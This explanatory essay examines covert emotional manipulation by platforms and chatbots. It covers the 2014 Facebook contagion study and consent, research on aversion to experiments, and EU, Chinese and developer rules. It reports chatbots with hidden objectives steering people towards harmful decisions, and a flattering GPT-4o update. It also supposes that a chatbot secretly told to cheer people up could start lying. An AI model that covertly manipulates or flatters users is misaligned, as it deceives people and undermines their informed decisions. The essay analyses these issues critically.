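Many of these questions came up in June 2014, after Facebook's researchers published their study of emotional contagion. Goel (2014), in *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry*, reported the company's position that its 1.28 billion monthly users had given blanket consent to its research as a condition of using the service. The paper called users' agreement to Facebook's data policy "informed consent". But the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment,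 when Facebook added the word. Informed consent also normally requires researchers to describe a study to people and let them decline.

Under US federal rules called the Common Rule, university researchers usually need an ethics board's approval to study people. Two of the study's three authors had worked on it at Cornell University, but Cornell's board decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, so the study received no meaningful outside review.

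The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule. Verma defended the decision to publish, given what the authors had told the editors, but wrote that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting participants opt out. Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Maryland law extends the Common Rule to companies.

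Lauren Weinstein, a privacy activist, wondered whether Facebook had killed anyone, given its scale and the number of depressed people using it. Brian Blau, a technology analyst, thought the company had done nothing illegal but had not done right by its customers. Adam Kramer, who led the study, apologised for the anxiety it had caused. He said the team wanted to find out whether friends' good news made people feel left out, and feared that friends' negativity might drive people away from Facebook. The study could therefore have served both users' welfare and Facebook's business.

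*Emotional Contagion*, from the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, suggests that the dispute may have helped prompt Facebook to set up its own ethical review. It may also have led companies to stop publishing such experiments. Companies could then keep running them without the public learning the results. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that when researchers run tests on social media platforms, nobody asks users for consent and users rarely find out.

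### Testing a change or simply making it

Companies often change a product for everyone without asking, and few people object. Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, thinks it is inconsistent to accept this but condemn a company that first tests the same change on half of its users.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this reaction with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Participants read that the director printed it on the doctors' badges, hung it on posters, or ran an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The researchers found the same pattern for blood pressure drugs, driverless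 cars and retirement plans, though not for basic income. Health workers reacted much like everyone else.

In the four studies where the researchers analysed people's explanations, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy did, although the director hadn't mentioned asking anyone in that case either.

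Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with either ingredient is bad for 30%, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is objectionable to 60%. For seven of Meyer's scenarios, they estimated how each person would rate the policy that person liked less. The average was 3.44, almost the same as the 3.48 for the experiments. They argue that the Facebook study caused outrage because it included a policy people would have found objectionable on its own.

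Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. So some people seem to object to experiments as such. But while 44% ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best.

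These results do little to excuse Facebook, because one of its groups saw fewer cheerful posts from friends. If Facebook had announced that it would hide happy news from everyone, users would probably have been furious. Meyer's argument better fits the group that saw fewer gloomy posts. Even there, it shows only that people should judge the experiment and the policy alike, which they could do by objecting to both. If the invented platform needs permission to calm a few thousand people in a trial, it also needs permission to calm 100 million as a policy.

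### Four cases

The table applies the accounts and tests to four things the platform might do.

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it produce faulty beliefs or feelings? | Does the influencer ignore reasons? | Which of the four AI criteria apply? | Would it survive being announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform quietly demotes hostile posts | Yes | Yes, if the anger was apt | Yes, if it judges posts only by tone | Intent and covertness; perhaps incentive and harm | Perhaps |
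| A user chooses a calmer feed | No | Only if it hides news the user needs | No | Intent | Yes |
| The platform publishes a forecast with a helpline number | No | Only if the forecast misleads people | No | None, if the aim is to inform | Yes |
| Chatbots have secret orders to cheer the nation | Yes | Yes, if people have good reason to be sad | Yes | Intent and covertness; perhaps incentive and harm | No |

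Quietly demoting angry posts is the hardest case. The platform could improve this practice by publishing the rule, demoting posts for threats and lies instead of an angry tone, and letting readers switch the rule off. The result would be close to the calmer feed that users choose.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. A chatbot secretly told to cheer people up might therefore start lying to them even if nobody asked it to lie.

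### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. A company can break this law without intending that result, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

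The European Commission published guidelines on the ban the same month. They don't bind the courts. In them, the Commission counts psychological harm as harm and accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques nobody intended. It also gives the example of a music service that detects listeners' emotions and chooses songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones, and thinks such a service is unlikely to cause significant harm.

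By that reasoning, the ban would probably not cover quiet demotion or secretly cheerful chatbots on an ordinary night. It might cover the chatbots if they kept people cheerful and at home while a flood approached. Under the Act, companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI, but need not disclose the instructions they gave it. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and a government might claim that exemption for its campaign. Its rules on recognising emotions apply only to biometric data, such as faces and voices, so they don't cover an anger index built from posts.

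The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with quiet demotion. Platforms' terms of service must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. If platforms demote a post for breaking their rules, they must usually tell its author why. A platform therefore couldn't legally hide a mood penalty that was one of its main criteria, though it might be able to hide a small one. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That gives people some choice, but the feed won't necessarily be calmer.

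The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to mental well-being, public debate and fundamental rights. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive features such as infinite scrolling. These duties cover small effects on many people better than the AI Act does, because a platform has to consider its service as a whole. But they don't settle whether a platform should steer public mood, since it could cite well-being as a reason to reduce the anger its index measures, or free expression as a reason not to.

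These duties cover a chatbot built into a very large platform, but may not cover a standalone chatbot app. Neither law forbids an accurate forecast with a helpline number.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, but exempt customer service, question-answering and work assistants.

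Companies may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or make them emotionally dependent. They also may not design services to control users' psychology. On its face, this would forbid an AI companion secretly designed to lift the nation's mood, even if nobody were harmed, which makes it stricter than the EU's ban.

But the same rules require companies to generate calming content when a user shows extreme emotions. That may be what a suicidal user needs, but a user who is furious about an unjust ruling may need something else. The regulator also ran the campaign against gloomy posts, so it is unlikely to punish companies for helping the government cheer people up. Fines under the rules are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

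The rules don't cover feeds. A separate Chinese regulation, in force since 2022, lets users switch off personalised recommendations but also requires platforms to spread "positive energy". A platform that quietly demotes angry posts may therefore be doing what the government wants.

Latham & Watkins also describe Chinese rules from March 2026 that require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health. If a new version of Facebook's experiment were run in China, it might need such a review, which the original never had.

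### What developers tell their chatbots

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI tells the models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. In September 2025 the company added a commitment not to let people use its models for large-scale manipulation.

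Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The constitution includes a version of the publicity test, by which if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also observes that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

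Both documents give reasons against following explicit orders to secretly lift the nation's mood. But both companies let business customers set a chatbot's tone, and "be upbeat" is an ordinary instruction. If a government quietly persuaded every company in the country to give that instruction, no single conversation would look suspicious.

The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which isn't always how they do behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction against sycophancy when the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025. Neither document applies to a platform's feed, so neither covers quiet demotion.

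### The gap for small shifts

None of these rules deals well with a platform that secretly makes 100 million people 0.4 points less angry. To apply the AI Act's ban, a regulator would have to show that the feed changed people's decisions and that significant harm was at least likely. It could argue that small harms add up, because the Commission's guidelines list scale and cumulative effects among the factors in judging harm. But it would still have to show that decisions changed, and it couldn't identify any of the 20,000 people who stayed away from the protest. The Digital Services Act doesn't limit how far a platform may shift its users' mood.

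Legislators could narrow the gap by making companies disclose any change they make to shift users' mood, even slightly. A company knows what it is trying to do, while outsiders would struggle to detect such a small shift.

Disclosure wouldn't help with a ranking system that had learned to change people's moods without being instructed to. Regulators would have to examine what the company rewards the system for, then run trials that compare how people feel under different feeds. These trials would resemble Facebook's, so regulators should get participants' consent first.
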